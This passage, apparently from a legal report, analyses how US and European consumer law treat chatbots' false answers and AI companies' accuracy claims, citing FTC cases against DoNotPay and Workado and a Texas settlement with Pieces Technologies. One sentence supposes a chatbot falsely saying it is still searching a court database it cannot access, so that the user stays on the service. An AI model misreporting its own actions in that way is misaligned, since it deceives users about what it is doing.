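### Intent and good faith

A practice can be deceptive under this test whatever the business intended. A customer who relies on a false refund promise is in the same position whether the shop lied, made a typing error or ran a chatbot that made up the answer. The usual remedy, an order to stop the practice, protects future customers and does not depend on anyone's guilt. American courts have therefore long rejected good faith as a defence to liability under Section 5.

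Intent can still count against a company. If a business wanted customers to interpret a claim a certain way, the FTC presumes that interpretation is reasonable. Intent can also lead the FTC to issue a broader order. In Kraft's case, the FTC extended its ban from cheese slices to the company's other cheese products, partly because the violation was serious and deliberate. For similar reasons, its order against ECM covered every environmental claim the company might make.

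Knowledge matters more for penalties. The FTC cannot obtain a civil penalty for an ordinary first violation of Section 5. It can seek one if a company broke a specific FTC rule and knew, or should have known from the circumstances, that the rule prohibited its conduct. It can also seek one if the agency had already held a practice deceptive in a contested case against someone else and the company then engaged in that practice, actually knowing it was unlawful. A shop that finds its bot's false promises in its complaint files and leaves the bot running has a worse record, but it does not owe a federal penalty for that reason alone.

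State laws differ on whether a business must know that its claim is false. Colorado's consumer statute covers a false claim about a product's characteristics only if the business made it knowingly or recklessly. In New Jersey, a false statement can break the law without any intent, but an omission must be knowing. Texas lets customers recover their economic losses in many cases without proof of knowledge, and allows up to three times that amount if the business acted knowingly. Recklessness may be the most important standard for chatbots. A company that launches a bot without testing it on the questions customers are bound to ask may not know that a particular answer is false, but it has ignored an obvious risk.

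### What an unhedged tone adds

In case A, the shop's promise is false however the bot phrased it, so the customer does not need to argue about tone. The bot's confidence only makes her belief easier to defend. A hedge could weaken her case, because the FTC distinguishes facts from opinions, which express a belief without certainty. But an opinion can still deceive if customers reasonably take it as a statement of fact, and the FTC generally treats an expert's opinion that way. A shop is the expert on its own returns policy, so "I think it's 60 days" is less of an excuse from its bot than from a stranger.

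Tone matters more if an unhedged answer also conveys that the company has some basis for what the chatbot states. That would be a claim about the developer's own service, so it would give the man in case B the link to trade that the deadline lacks.

The best support for this reading comes from advertising law. According to the FTC, most advertisements that make objective claims imply that the advertiser has specific grounds for them, and an advertiser that lacks those grounds deceives its customers. Ordinary conversation works similarly. If a station employee tells a passenger that the last train leaves at 11.40, the passenger assumes the employee has seen a timetable. A chatbot gives the same impression when it states an exact deadline and names a statute. The impression is stronger if the chatbot has hedged other answers, because users learn to treat an unhedged answer as certain.

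One good objection is that an advertiser decides on a claim in advance and can gather evidence before publishing it, whereas a chatbot generates its answer on demand, and customers may realise that nobody at the company has seen it. Another is that if the tone is always the same, experienced users can't learn anything from it about a particular answer. In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, 81% reported at least one inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days (Warren, Eser and colleagues, *When Should I Trust This?*, 2026). On average, respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that they assume AI answers are accurate unless proven otherwise.

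The theory would also make a lucky guess deceptive, because the chatbot would have had no basis for its answer. Advertising law already works this way, since a seller without evidence breaks the rule even if its claim turns out to be true. But a general chatbot may answer millions of questions a day, far more than the number of claims an advertiser makes. A court would have to decide what counts as a basis for each answer, whether a source the chatbot consulted, a good record on similar questions, or something else.

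### Experiments on the wording of answers

Psychologists and computer scientists have tested part of this dispute by changing how an AI system expresses its confidence. In the largest of these experiments, also by Warren and colleagues, 5,151 American adults each saw a screenshot of one chatbot conversation about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The chatbot's answer was correct in half the conditions and wrong in the other half, such as advice to water a snake plant every day. Some participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, shown as a label, a speech bubble, a percentage, or a phrase in the answer combined with source icons.

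Participants rated the accuracy of answers on a five-point scale. Answers with a high-confidence sign scored 3.77 and those with a low-confidence sign scored 3.62. Correct answers also scored 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so expressing confidence raised the rating by about as much as being right did. The sign's effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. The differences were small, though, and participants were judging a screenshot with nothing at stake. The researchers also interviewed eight users, who disagreed about what "confidence" meant. One took it to mean "you double-checked, you verified", which is close to the implied claim a plaintiff in case B would want to prove.

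In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether wording alone affects how often people notice errors in an AI's reasoning. They gave each of 800 participants one AI-written moral judgment with an image and a chain of reasoning, and planted an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail in many of the chains. The reasoning used hedges such as "might" and "perhaps", neutral wording, or emphatic words such as "definitely" and "obvious". With hedged wording, 50.4% of participants reported an error, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 40.5% for confident wording. Trust in the system and agreement with its judgment hardly changed across the three versions.

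Most of the drop therefore came between neutral and emphatic wording, with little difference between hedged and neutral. That weakens the argument that omitting a hedge is enough to mislead people, at least for moral judgments. But participants could check an invented detail against the image in front of them, while the customer in case A had nothing on her screen that would have exposed the false returns policy.

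Older experiments suggest that chatbots' default style already makes people too trusting. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 participants read models' explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. They overestimated it when they read the standard explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. They overestimated less when the wording matched the model's internal probability for its answer. The researchers chose many questions on which the models were unsure, and the three models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, are now old, so the size of the overestimate may not carry over to current chatbots.

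First-person wording can have a large effect on whether people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared phrases that introduce an answer and found that people relied on it 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". Warren and colleagues add that openings such as "I'm not sure, but..." also changed trust and reliance in an earlier experiment, and that the effect depended heavily on the exact phrase.

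Telling users more about an AI's uncertainty does not always help them. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at spotting errors. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cautions that laboratory studies establish a cue's effect under controlled conditions, while users of real chatbots encounter many cues at once.

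The experiments support the claim that confident wording makes a false answer more likely to mislead. They offer much less support for the claim that customers take an unhedged answer as a promise that the company has a basis for it. That implied promise is nearer the faint end of the range described in *Kraft*, so a plaintiff would be wise to commission a survey like the one that settled *ECM*, asking users what basis, if any, they think an unhedged answer has.

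### One false answer to one customer

Consumer law often uses the term "practices", which suggests repeated conduct. But a chatbot may give a false answer only once, since the same question can produce different text each time. The leading European authority on single mistakes is *UPC Magyarország* (C-388/13, 2015), a Court of Justice of the European Union ruling on a Hungarian cable television company.

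A subscriber, Mr Szabó, wanted to cancel his contract on the last day he had paid for, and asked UPC which period his latest bill covered. UPC replied that it ran until 10 February 2011, but the correct date was 10 January. He cancelled from February, and UPC charged him 5,243 forints for the extra time, during which he was also paying another provider. The consumer inspectorate fined UPC 25,000 forints. A Budapest court set the fine aside, reasoning that an isolated clerical error was not a "practice", that the company had not meant to mislead, and that the subscriber could have found the right date elsewhere. Hungary's supreme court then asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive.

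The Court of Justice of the European Union held that one wrong reply to one consumer was enough to breach the directive. The directive sets no minimum number of incidents or victims, and adding one would leave businesses and consumers unsure which conduct was covered. It would also force a consumer to prove that the company had harmed other people, which is extremely difficult in practice. The judges found the lack of intent "entirely irrelevant", and gave no weight to the small size of the loss or to the argument that Mr Szabó could have checked. They also held that a regulator need not show separately that the company fell short of professional diligence. Frequency, intent and the degree of harm can still affect the penalty. Lexgo, a Belgian legal news site, notes that the Court went against the opinion of its Advocate General, who advises the judges before they rule.

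There seems to be little reason to treat a chatbot operator more leniently than UPC, since a fabricated date in a reply about a customer's bill does the same damage as a mistyped one. The ruling applies only when the false information concerns one of the matters listed in the directive, such as the product's main characteristics, its price or the consumer's rights.

In the United States, Section 5 prohibits deceptive "acts or practices", so its wording does not require a pattern either. The main limit is the FTC's choice of cases. The agency may bring a complaint only if doing so is in the public interest, and in 1929 the Supreme Court ended an FTC case about two Washington shops with similar names because the dispute was essentially private. The FTC also says in its policy statement that it will look more closely before suing over cheap, frequently bought products that customers can easily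 judge for themselves. It would be unlikely to sue over a false answer about one customer's shoe refund, but it might if a chatbot gave the same answer in thousands of chats.

State laws are worded differently. California's Unfair Competition Law has covered a single unfair or fraudulent business "act" since the legislature added that word in 1992. New York's courts require "consumer-oriented" conduct. In a 1995 case about a bank's dealings with two union funds, the state's highest court excluded private contract disputes unique to the parties but did not require repeated deception. The bank's conduct qualified because it had treated the funds like any other customers opening an account. A support bot's false answer to a routine question from the public fits this reasoning well, even if only one customer can prove she received it. An odd reply to an unusual request would fit less easily.

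### The refund promise and the one-year deadline

Case A comfortably meets the first two elements of the FTC's test. The promise was express, and 60 days for worn shoes is generous but not absurd. The shop would point to the correct policy on its website, but the customer asked the shop's bot so that she would not have to search for that page. Under the FTC's approach, accurate information elsewhere does not necessarily correct a false statement, and under *UPC* it does not matter that the customer could have looked it up.

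In case B, the deadline was equally explicit, and the invented statute made it more convincing. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), reviewing earlier experiments, reports that users tend to trust answers with references even when the references are fabricated. The developer would reply that a sensible person checks legal advice before risking a claim. Nearly everyone in the survey by Warren and colleagues reported checking some AI answers, but only 14 of the 1,000 always did so. Of those surveyed, 77% considered it important to know when a chatbot is unsure about legal matters. An unhedged answer leaves out that information, and at least a significant minority of reasonable people would probably believe it.

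A less certain answer could change the result. If the chatbot had said that it was not sure, that the limit might be a year, and that the man should confirm it with an employment adviser at once, the date would still be false, but a reasonable reader would know not to plan around it. In Europe, *UPC* answers the objections that he was only one customer and could have checked, but a dismissal deadline is not obviously among the matters the directive lists. He would have to argue that the answer misled him about the service itself, such as whether it was fit for legal questions.

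## Whether the false statement matters to the customer's decision

A false answer is deceptive under Section 5 only if it is material, which the FTC defines as likely to affect "a consumer's choice of or conduct regarding a product". If customers are likely to believe the answer but do nothing differently because of it, it is not deceptive. Most of the difficulty in applying this definition to chatbots comes from the words "regarding a product", because people also use chatbots for decisions that have nothing to do with shopping.

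### Likely effect, reliance and loss

Materiality concerns a statement's likely effect on customers in general, while reliance, causation and injury concern what happened to a particular person. Suppose the shoe shop's bot in case A promises 60-day returns to two people. One has already decided to buy and never thinks about returns, so she does not rely on the promise. The other buys because of the promise but keeps the shoes because they are comfortable, so he relies on it but loses nothing. The promise is material in both chats because a generous returns policy tends to sway shoppers.

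The FTC must show that a false statement is material, but it doesn't have to find a customer who was deceived, as Free Press (2026), a US advocacy group, noted in comments to the agency. A negligent misrepresentation claim, by contrast, requires that the customer justifiably relied on the statement.

In its 1983 policy statement, the FTC calls injury and materiality "different names for the same concept". Injury in this sense means that customers would have chosen differently if they had known the truth, whether or not they lost money.

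The FTC also judges materiality by what customers actually prefer, whether or not they have good reason to prefer it. If shoppers prefer shoes from Portugal, a chatbot's false claim that a pair comes from there is material even if Portuguese shoes are no better. A real difference between two products is immaterial if customers don't care about it.

### What the FTC presumes

The FTC can often presume materiality without a survey. Its policy statement covers several kinds of claim:

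- express claims;
- implied claims that the seller intended to make;
- claims that the seller knew or should have known were false, and omissions of facts that it knew or should have known customers would need;
- claims that significantly involve health, safety or other matters that would concern a reasonable customer;
- depending on the facts, claims about a product's central characteristics, such as its purpose, efficacy or cost.

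Claims about performance, durability, warranties or quality are also likely to be material. A company can offer evidence to rebut any of these presumptions.

In note 48 of the policy statement, the FTC promises "special caution" to make sure that implied claims outside the list are material. It may need a reliable survey, credible testimony or evidence about prices. In a case about the painkiller Anacin, the agency reasoned that a large price gap between Anacin and plain aspirin would suggest that buyers cared about Anacin's supposedly special ingredient. Similarly, if customers pay more for a chatbot because its developer calls it more accurate, the higher price suggests that accuracy matters to them.

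Critics say the FTC has relied too readily on presumptions of materiality. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE 2017) argued that the agency effectively nullified the materiality requirement in its case against Nomi, a company that tracked shoppers' phones in stores. Two commissioners dissented in that case.

The presumption for express claims also has a weaker basis when a chatbot makes the claim. The FTC borrowed its reasoning from the Supreme Court, which assumed that a business promotes its products because it believes customers are interested in the advertising. Nobody at the shoe shop decided to promote 60-day returns, so that reasoning doesn't apply. The chat itself is better evidence, because the customer asked about returns just before buying, which suggests that they mattered to her. A question to a general chatbot also shows that the subject mattered to the user,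 but not that it mattered to any choice about a product.

### Transactional decisions in Europe

The test in European law is whether a practice is likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision" that they would not otherwise have taken. The directive's definition covers decisions about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, or to exercise a contractual right in relation to it, including decisions not to act.

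The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained the requirement in *Trento Sviluppo v AGCM* (2013). A leaflet for an Italian supermarket group advertised a laptop at a promotional price, but a customer who went to the Trento shop during the promotion found it unavailable. After Italy's competition authority fined two companies, an Italian court asked whether false information was enough by itself to make a practice misleading, because the directive's language versions seemed to differ. The CJEU held that the information must also be likely to change a transactional decision. But it interpreted such decisions broadly, to include any decision directly related to a purchase, such as entering the shop.

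UK legislation uses the same concept, which does not require a purchase. *Unfair commercial practices* (2025), published by the British regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), gives examples that include clicking through a website, agreeing to a sales presentation and exercising a right to a refund.

Esposito and Ferreira (2024) argue in *Addictive Design as an Unfair Commercial Practice* that using an online platform more often or for longer is also a transactional decision. This is their own reading of the directive, in a paper about designs that exploit users' psychological weaknesses. If they are right, a false statement could be material because it keeps someone on the service. For example, a chatbot might say it is still searching a court database that it cannot access, and the user might stay to wait for the result.

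### Which decision a fabrication affects

A false answer can affect whether a customer buys something from the deployer, whether they start, stop or continue using the chatbot itself, and personal decisions such as whether to take a medicine or when to file a legal claim. People use chatbots for personal decisions a large part of the time. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment to the FTC from a Washington think tank, lists legal and financial guidance and support for medical decisions among the common uses.

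Purchase decisions clearly satisfy both the American and the European test. Subscription decisions do too, but a single false answer usually affects them only slightly. The man in case B might be a little more likely to renew after reading an exact deadline and a statute than after reading "I don't know", because the fabrication made the service look better than it was. General claims about the chatbot, such as the 98% accuracy figure in case D, are much more likely to influence whether people pay.

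Whether an effect on a personal decision is enough is the hard question. The argument that it is enough under Section 5 runs as follows:

1. A false statement is material if it is likely to affect customers' conduct regarding a product, including how they use it after buying it.
2. What a general chatbot supplies is answers, and people use it by asking questions and acting on the replies.
3. Acting on a reply is therefore conduct regarding the product.
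4. A false reply about a legal deadline is likely to change what the user does.
5. The false reply is therefore material.

The premise that a false statement can matter by affecting what customers do after purchase has good support. The FTC's policy statement cites the agency's 1982 complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for installing oil filters, which affected what owners did with cars they already had. An outline of FTC law by Fair refers to decisions "to buy or use the product". The policy statement also cites the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that publishes summaries of US law. The institute defines a fact as material if a reasonable person would consider it important in deciding how to act, whether or not money is involved.

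The third step is the weak one. Volkswagen's instructions were about its own cars, so an owner who followed them misused the product. But the man in case B used the chatbot as its developer intended and then made a decision about his former employer. In comments on the FTC's 2026 draft policy, ICLE quotes the agency's test of whether customers would have chosen differently, adding "in the marketplace" in brackets. On this reading, consumer law protects customers' choices about products and leaves their other decisions to other laws. Otherwise a wrong oven temperature in a cookbook or a wrong opening time in a guidebook would be material, and the FTC could end up checking the facts in everything people pay to read.

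ICLE also objects that the First Amendment protects chatbot answers as expression, and that the government may not penalise them merely because they are false, although it may act against false advertising. A narrow reading of materiality would help keep the FTC out of that dispute.

The objection is persuasive if the material statement is the deadline itself, but less so if it is a claim about the service. According to the policy statement, offering a product for sale implies that it is fit for the purposes for which it is sold. When it announced its draft policy, the FTC (2026) pointed to representations about the "effectiveness and suitability of AI systems for various tasks". If a developer promotes its chatbot for legal questions, customers who know that it invents statutes might stop using it for that purpose, or stop paying. The decision at stake is then whether to use or pay for the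 chatbot, and the man's missed deadline illustrates why the claim about the service matters.

Such a claim about performance would probably be presumed material. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, accuses the FTC of disregarding note 48 by presuming that one implied claim is material across the whole AI industry. But he accepts that claims about performance, efficacy, health or safety should be presumed material. The man in case B would still have to show that the developer made the claim and that it was false, and one bad answer is weak evidence that a service is unfit for legal questions.

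In Europe, he would find it harder to rely directly on the deadline. The directive's definition mentions exercising a contractual right, but only one "in relation to the product", and his right to challenge the dismissal has nothing to do with the chatbot. The argument is easier to make under American law because the word "conduct" is broader.

### From a refund right to a football score

The 60-day promise in case A is easily material, since it makes the purchase seem less risky and affects the customer's later decision to send the shoes back. The opposite error would also be material. A customer wrongly told that she could not return unworn shoes might keep a pair she was entitled to send back. If a general chatbot invented the same refund right, it would influence the same purchase, but its developer would not be selling the shoes. A claim against the developer could therefore fail for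 lack of the link to trade that the European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD)* requires.

An invented professional title is nearly as clear a case if the business sells that professional's services. The Hamm court found the doctors' false titles commercially relevant. Germany's UWG prohibits businesses from misleading customers about qualifications, and Eibl and Schulenburg (2026), who work for a regional medical association, report that courts apply this strictly to doctors. A Frankfurt court ruled against a general practitioner who advertised his training and work as a "doctor for aesthetic medicine", because patients would take this for a specialist title and no such title exists. A Düsseldorf court held that calling a specialist in internal medicine an "oncologist" could mislead patients, even though he was qualified to give chemotherapy.

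If the clinic corrected a false title at the first appointment, before the patient paid, the correction would probably come too late, because after *Trento Sviluppo* booking the appointment itself looks like a transactional decision. The FTC takes a similar view of misleading "door openers". It found Encyclopaedia Britannica's sales methods deceptive because its representatives misstated why they were contacting people, even though customers learned the truth before they bought anything.

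Whether an invented drug dose is material depends more on who is selling what. If an online pharmacy's bot gives the wrong dose for a medicine the pharmacy sells, the answer resembles Volkswagen's instructions, and the FTC's presumption for health claims applies. If a general chatbot gives the same dose for pills the user already has, it affects a personal decision. This is still the best case for extending materiality to such decisions in the United States, because the policy statement singles out health and safety and the answer would obviously be likely to affect what the user does. The European definition covers decisions about buying, keeping or paying for something, so it probably doesn't cover taking two tablets instead of one, unless the user has to buy more.

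How much an invented court case matters depends on the customer. A law firm pays for a research tool so that its lawyers can find real cases, and a fabricated one affects how they use the tool for that purpose. It also hides a defect that would influence whether the firm renews. Someone without a lawyer might start a hopeless lawsuit because of the same fabrication, which raises the dispute over personal decisions again. A reader who is just curious about legal history would probably do nothing differently.

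Suppose a chatbot tells a football fan that last night's match ended 3–1 when it was a 1–1 draw. The answer is an express claim, so the FTC would presume it is material, but the developer could easily rebut that presumption if people who ask such questions rarely act on the answer. The result changes if a bookmaker's bot gives the false score to a customer deciding whether to place another bet. Repeated errors can also change the result, because a sports service that gets every fifth score wrong has a performance problem that subscribers would want to know about.

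### The argument that everyone knows chatbots err

A developer might argue, much as Aesthetify did, that no answer is material because users know that any answer could be false. The developer could cite ICLE's comments, which list warnings from the main developers, including OpenAI's statement that accuracy "will never reach 100%" and Google's instruction not to rely on Gemini for medical, legal or financial advice.

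Knowing that a source sometimes errs does not stop people from acting on it. Someone who knows that weather forecasts can be wrong may still cancel a picnic when the forecast is for rain. Similarly, a user who believes that nine legal answers in ten are correct has a strong reason to act on the next one, and a general warning about errors does not identify which answer is false. If knowing about errors kept a chatbot's answers from influencing decisions, it would also be hard to explain why anyone pays for one.

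Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* reports that the FTC's draft policy cites a developer's finding that consumers accept AI outputs without further fact-checking more than 90% of the time. Sayyed replies that this may show reliance but doesn't show what customers expect of a system's training objectives. That is a fair criticism of the draft, which is about developers that steer their systems towards undisclosed aims. It matters less for an ordinary fabrication, where the issue is whether people are likely to act on a false fact. But the figure covers outputs of every kind, and people may skip the check because little depends on the answer, so a plaintiff in case B would need evidence about legal questions.

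The developer's argument is better suited to influencing which cases the FTC brings. The agency is more cautious about bringing cases over cheap, frequently bought products, and that caution could apply to chatbots. Sayyed points out that many are inexpensive and that people use them repeatedly and compare them side by side. He also recognises that some outputs are harder to evaluate than others. A football fan can discover a wrong score within seconds, while the man in case B may not discover that his deadline was wrong until a tribunal rejects his claim.

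## Sales talk and accuracy claims that can be tested

Developers that warn users about errors also advertise how well their chatbots work. The developer in case D advertised 98% accuracy on legal questions. It can still argue that the claim was only sales talk, or produce evidence that it was true.

### Puffery

Puffery is vague or plainly exaggerated praise that no reasonable customer takes as a statement of fact. Some praise is puffery because nobody can measure it, such as a café's claim to be the friendliest in town. Other claims are measurable but so exaggerated that customers don't take them seriously. In *Heinz W. Kirchner* (1963), one of the FTC decisions that Sayyed cites on puffery, a company advertised a swimming aid as "invisible" under a bathing suit. The aid was visible, but the FTC thought few buyers would take the word literally. The European directive similarly allows obvious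 exaggeration.

The phrases AI companies use range from slogans with almost no factual content to exact error rates. The last column of this table gives predictions based on the two tests, not rulings.

| Phrase | What someone could check | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "Meet your thinking partner" | Nothing definite | Puffery |
| "Like an expert in your pocket" | Little, unless the advertisement names a field | Puffery on its own |
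| "Truth-seeking AI companion" | What the developer trained the model to aim for | Puffery as a claim about accuracy |
| "PhD-level" | Scores against people with doctorates in a named subject | A factual claim if tied to a subject or test |
| "Hallucination-free" | Whether the tool has ever fabricated anything | A factual claim |
| "Fewer than 1 severe hallucination per 100,000" | The number of errors, once the company defines its terms | A factual claim |

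The FTC's 2026 draft policy quotes the top three phrases from AI developers' marketing. Sayyed defends them as aspirational language that nobody could prove false. He argues that if the FTC believes customers read a specific promise into one of them, it should produce surveys or testimony for each company. He is probably right about the phrases on their own, since a thinking partner can be useful and still be wrong quite often, and a chatbot can seek the truth without finding it.

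"PhD-level" is harder to classify. If a developer has put the same chemistry questions to its model and to people with doctorates, the phrase summarises a measurement. Without a subject or a test, it may be only praise. Either way, customers learn little from it about fabrication, because a model can match chemists' exam scores and still invent a source when it lacks an answer.

"Hallucination-free" is the riskiest phrase in the table for a company to use, because one confirmed fabrication proves the advertising false. A claim of 98% accuracy can still be true after a wrong answer.

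### The "robot lawyer"

A slogan can become a factual claim when the text around it is specific. DoNotPay, which charged subscribers $36 every two months, used the slogan "the world's first robot lawyer" on its website, in app stores and on TikTok. The phrase alone might pass for a joke, but according to the FTC's *Complaint*, issued in January 2025, the company also offered "perfectly valid legal documents" and an "ironclad" demand letter tailored to the customer's case, and warned people against "iffy" templates. Its website displayed a quotation comparing the service with human lawyers. The quotation appeared to come from the Los Angeles Times, but a high-school student had written it for a part of the newspaper's website that publishes young people's work.

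The FTC concluded that DoNotPay had claimed its service operated like a human lawyer by applying the relevant law to each subscriber's situation and using legal knowledge to avoid complications such as statutes of limitations (deadlines for bringing a claim). An outsider can test whether software does these things.

By the FTC's account, DoNotPay's service did much less than the company advertised. A customer who wanted to sue over an assault typed a short phrase describing the incident. The software produced a half-page letter that included the phrase, demanded money and warned that refusing to settle could be costly. DoNotPay had connected its service to OpenAI's ChatGPT, but nobody had trained any of the technology on a comprehensive, current collection of American law. Employees had not tested the documents and advice that most of the legal features generated, and the company had hired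 no lawyers to test them. Another feature was supposed to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the customer's email address, but the FTC said it could not do this.

DoNotPay had reason to know that calling its service the world's first robot lawyer was a problem. In January 2022, its chief executive promised the State Bar of California, which regulates lawyers there, to stop using the phrase. The FTC found it still in use in both major app stores in November 2023.

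The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* requires it to pay $193,000 and to email people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company may not claim that its service works like a human lawyer, or make other claims about the service's performance, without "competent and reliable evidence". The order defines this as tests or other evidence based on the expertise of professionals in the field. Qualified people must have produced and evaluated that evidence objectively, using methods the profession generally accepts as accurate.

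All five commissioners had voted to bring the case. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, who became the agency's chairman in 2025, criticised the same promises and lack of testing in a separate statement. Sayyed also accepts that the ordinary rules on deception apply when a company says, without evidence, that its AI replaces a lawyer.

The FTC did not accuse DoNotPay of deceiving a particular customer with a wrong answer, but its approach would help the man in case B if the developer had advertised its chatbot in the same way. The FTC treated the handling of legal deadlines as part of what "robot lawyer" conveyed, so an invented one-year deadline would be evidence that the advertising was false. The man would not have to argue that the deadline itself was a statement in trade. A series of wrong deadlines would be much stronger evidence than one.

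### Evidence before the claim

The FTC's main charge against DoNotPay was that the company's claims were false or that it lacked proper evidence for them when it made them. A business must have such evidence, called substantiation, before it makes a factual claim about its product. The FTC can therefore win a case about a chatbot's advertised accuracy either by proving that the chatbot is less accurate than advertised or by showing that the company had no adequate basis for the figure. To show the latter, the agency does not have to determine how accurate the chatbot is.

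The rule goes back to *Pfizer* (1972), an FTC decision about a sunburn treatment. To decide how much evidence a company needs for a claim, the FTC considers the kind of product and claim, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of gathering evidence, and the amount experts would consider reasonable. An advertiser that mentions a level of proof, as in "tests show 98% accuracy", must have at least that proof. In *POM Wonderful* (2015), a federal appeals court agreed with the FTC that a company needed a randomised clinical trial before claiming that its pomegranate juice treated or prevented disease. By the same reasoning, a developer should need better evidence to recommend its chatbot for drug doses than for recipes.

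There is less agreement about what counts as good evidence for an AI accuracy claim. According to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), the standards are still developing but will probably require information about how a company both trained and tested its model.

Customers who sue often cannot win just by showing that the seller lacks evidence for a claim. In *National Council Against Health Fraud v. King Bio* (2003), a case about homeopathic remedies, a California appeals court held that private plaintiffs must prove the advertising false. Public authorities in California can demand the seller's evidence. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, European courts and authorities may similarly require a trader to prove a factual claim, and may treat the claim as inaccurate if the proof is missing or inadequate.

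Workado sold an AI Content Detector, a tool that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the company also told customers that it had developed the tool using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes a model trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing, although Workado's users were submitting marketing content. The model was correct about 53% of the time on non-academic text written by AI.

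The head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau said the product "did no better than a coin toss". Whether that comparison is fair depends on which texts were tested. The agency's press release describes 53% as the accuracy rate on general-purpose content, but its legal analysis describes it as the rate on AI-generated text. If every text in the test was AI-generated, the figure is only the share of AI text that the tool caught. A detector that caught 53% of AI text and never flagged human writing would be much better than a coin toss. This ambiguity does not justify the 98% claim, but it makes the 53% figure harder to interpret than the coin-toss comparison suggests.

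The commissioners approved the final order by three votes to none. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* gives the date as 28 August 2025. Workado may not advertise the effectiveness of its detectors without competent and reliable evidence, must keep that evidence, and must email customers about the settlement. The published terms also required it to post a description of its evidence online within a day of making a claim, which lets competitors and sceptical customers examine the test. Each violation of a final order can bring a civil penalty of up to $53,088, so a company that repeats its claim risks far more than it did the first time.

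The FTC has brought similar cases over AI products that do not generate text. It alleged that IntelliVision lacked adequate evidence for claims that its facial recognition software was highly accurate and free of racial and gender bias. It accused Evolv, which sells AI-powered security scanners to schools and other venues, of exaggerating the scanners' ability to detect weapons and ignore harmless objects. Both companies settled. Jindia, Benavidez and Wood (2026), in *Comments of Free Press*, contrast these targeted cases with the FTC's draft policy. They oppose the draft but accept that the agency should act against deceptive claims about verifiable performance. Sayyed, who attacks the draft for different reasons, agrees on this point.

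### A rate of 1 in 100,000

Texas has taken action over the hallucination rates advertised by Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts summaries of hospital patients' records for medical staff. According to Healthcare Dive, the company advertised a rate of "critical" hallucinations below 0.001% and a rate of "severe" ones below 1 in 100,000 (the same limit).

Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton considered the figures "likely inaccurate" and potentially deceptive to hospitals. In September 2024 he announced a settlement, which his office's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024) described as the first of its kind. The settlement was an assurance of voluntary compliance, a set of promises that the parties had asked a state court to approve the month before (Holland & Knight, 2024). Texas law allows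 penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (Privacy World, *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims*, 2024), but Pieces said the agreement was not a financial settlement.

Pieces must clearly explain in its advertising what its metrics mean or, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, have an outside auditor substantiate them. The agreement lasts five years, but Pieces can ask the attorney general to end it after one. The company denied wrongdoing and told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its fabrication rate accurately. The settlement did not establish the true rate, because neither side had to prove its position at trial.

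A short calculation shows how much evidence such a claim needs. Suppose a company checks n summaries, chosen at random and independently, and finds no severe errors. The true rate may still be above zero, because the company may have been lucky. If the true rate is p, the chance that all n checks are clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

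For small error rates, the solution is approximately

p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean checks, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. A claim of fewer than 1 in 100,000 needs about 300,000 clean checks. If the checkers find just one severe error, the company needs a sample of about 474,000 to support the same claim.

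If a doctor needs five minutes to compare a summary with the patient's record, 300,000 checks take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one person. Doctors also miss errors, and if they notice only half of the severe ones, the company needs twice as many clean checks. Software could check faster, but the company would then have to find out how many errors the software misses.

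Pieces had plenty of summaries to sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company had generated more than 5.4 million. But a company may not have checked every summary it generated, and a hospital that files no complaint may still have found errors. The calculation doesn't prove that Pieces's figure was wrong, but it gives a regulator an obvious reason to ask how many summaries someone checked. If a company answered that it had checked 5,000 and found no errors, the true error rate could still be 60 in 100,000, and a claim like Pieces's would lack substantiation.

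By the same calculation, no number of checks that find no hallucinations can establish a rate of zero, so a company cannot support a "hallucination-free" claim by sampling alone. It would need a design that rules out fabrication, such as a search tool that only displays passages copied word for word from a database.

### What a percentage leaves out

A company can also mislead customers with a correct figure if they misunderstand what it counts. Suppose that 1% of a tool's summaries contain a false statement and the company classes one in a thousand of those summaries as severely wrong. It can then truthfully advertise a severe error rate of 1 in 100,000. Out of 5.4 million summaries, 54 would be severely wrong, but 54,000 would contain a false statement. These numbers are not estimates for Pieces, but they show why the definitions in the Texas agreement matter. A hospital might count any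 wrong drug allergy as severe, while the company might leave out one that a nurse noticed in time.

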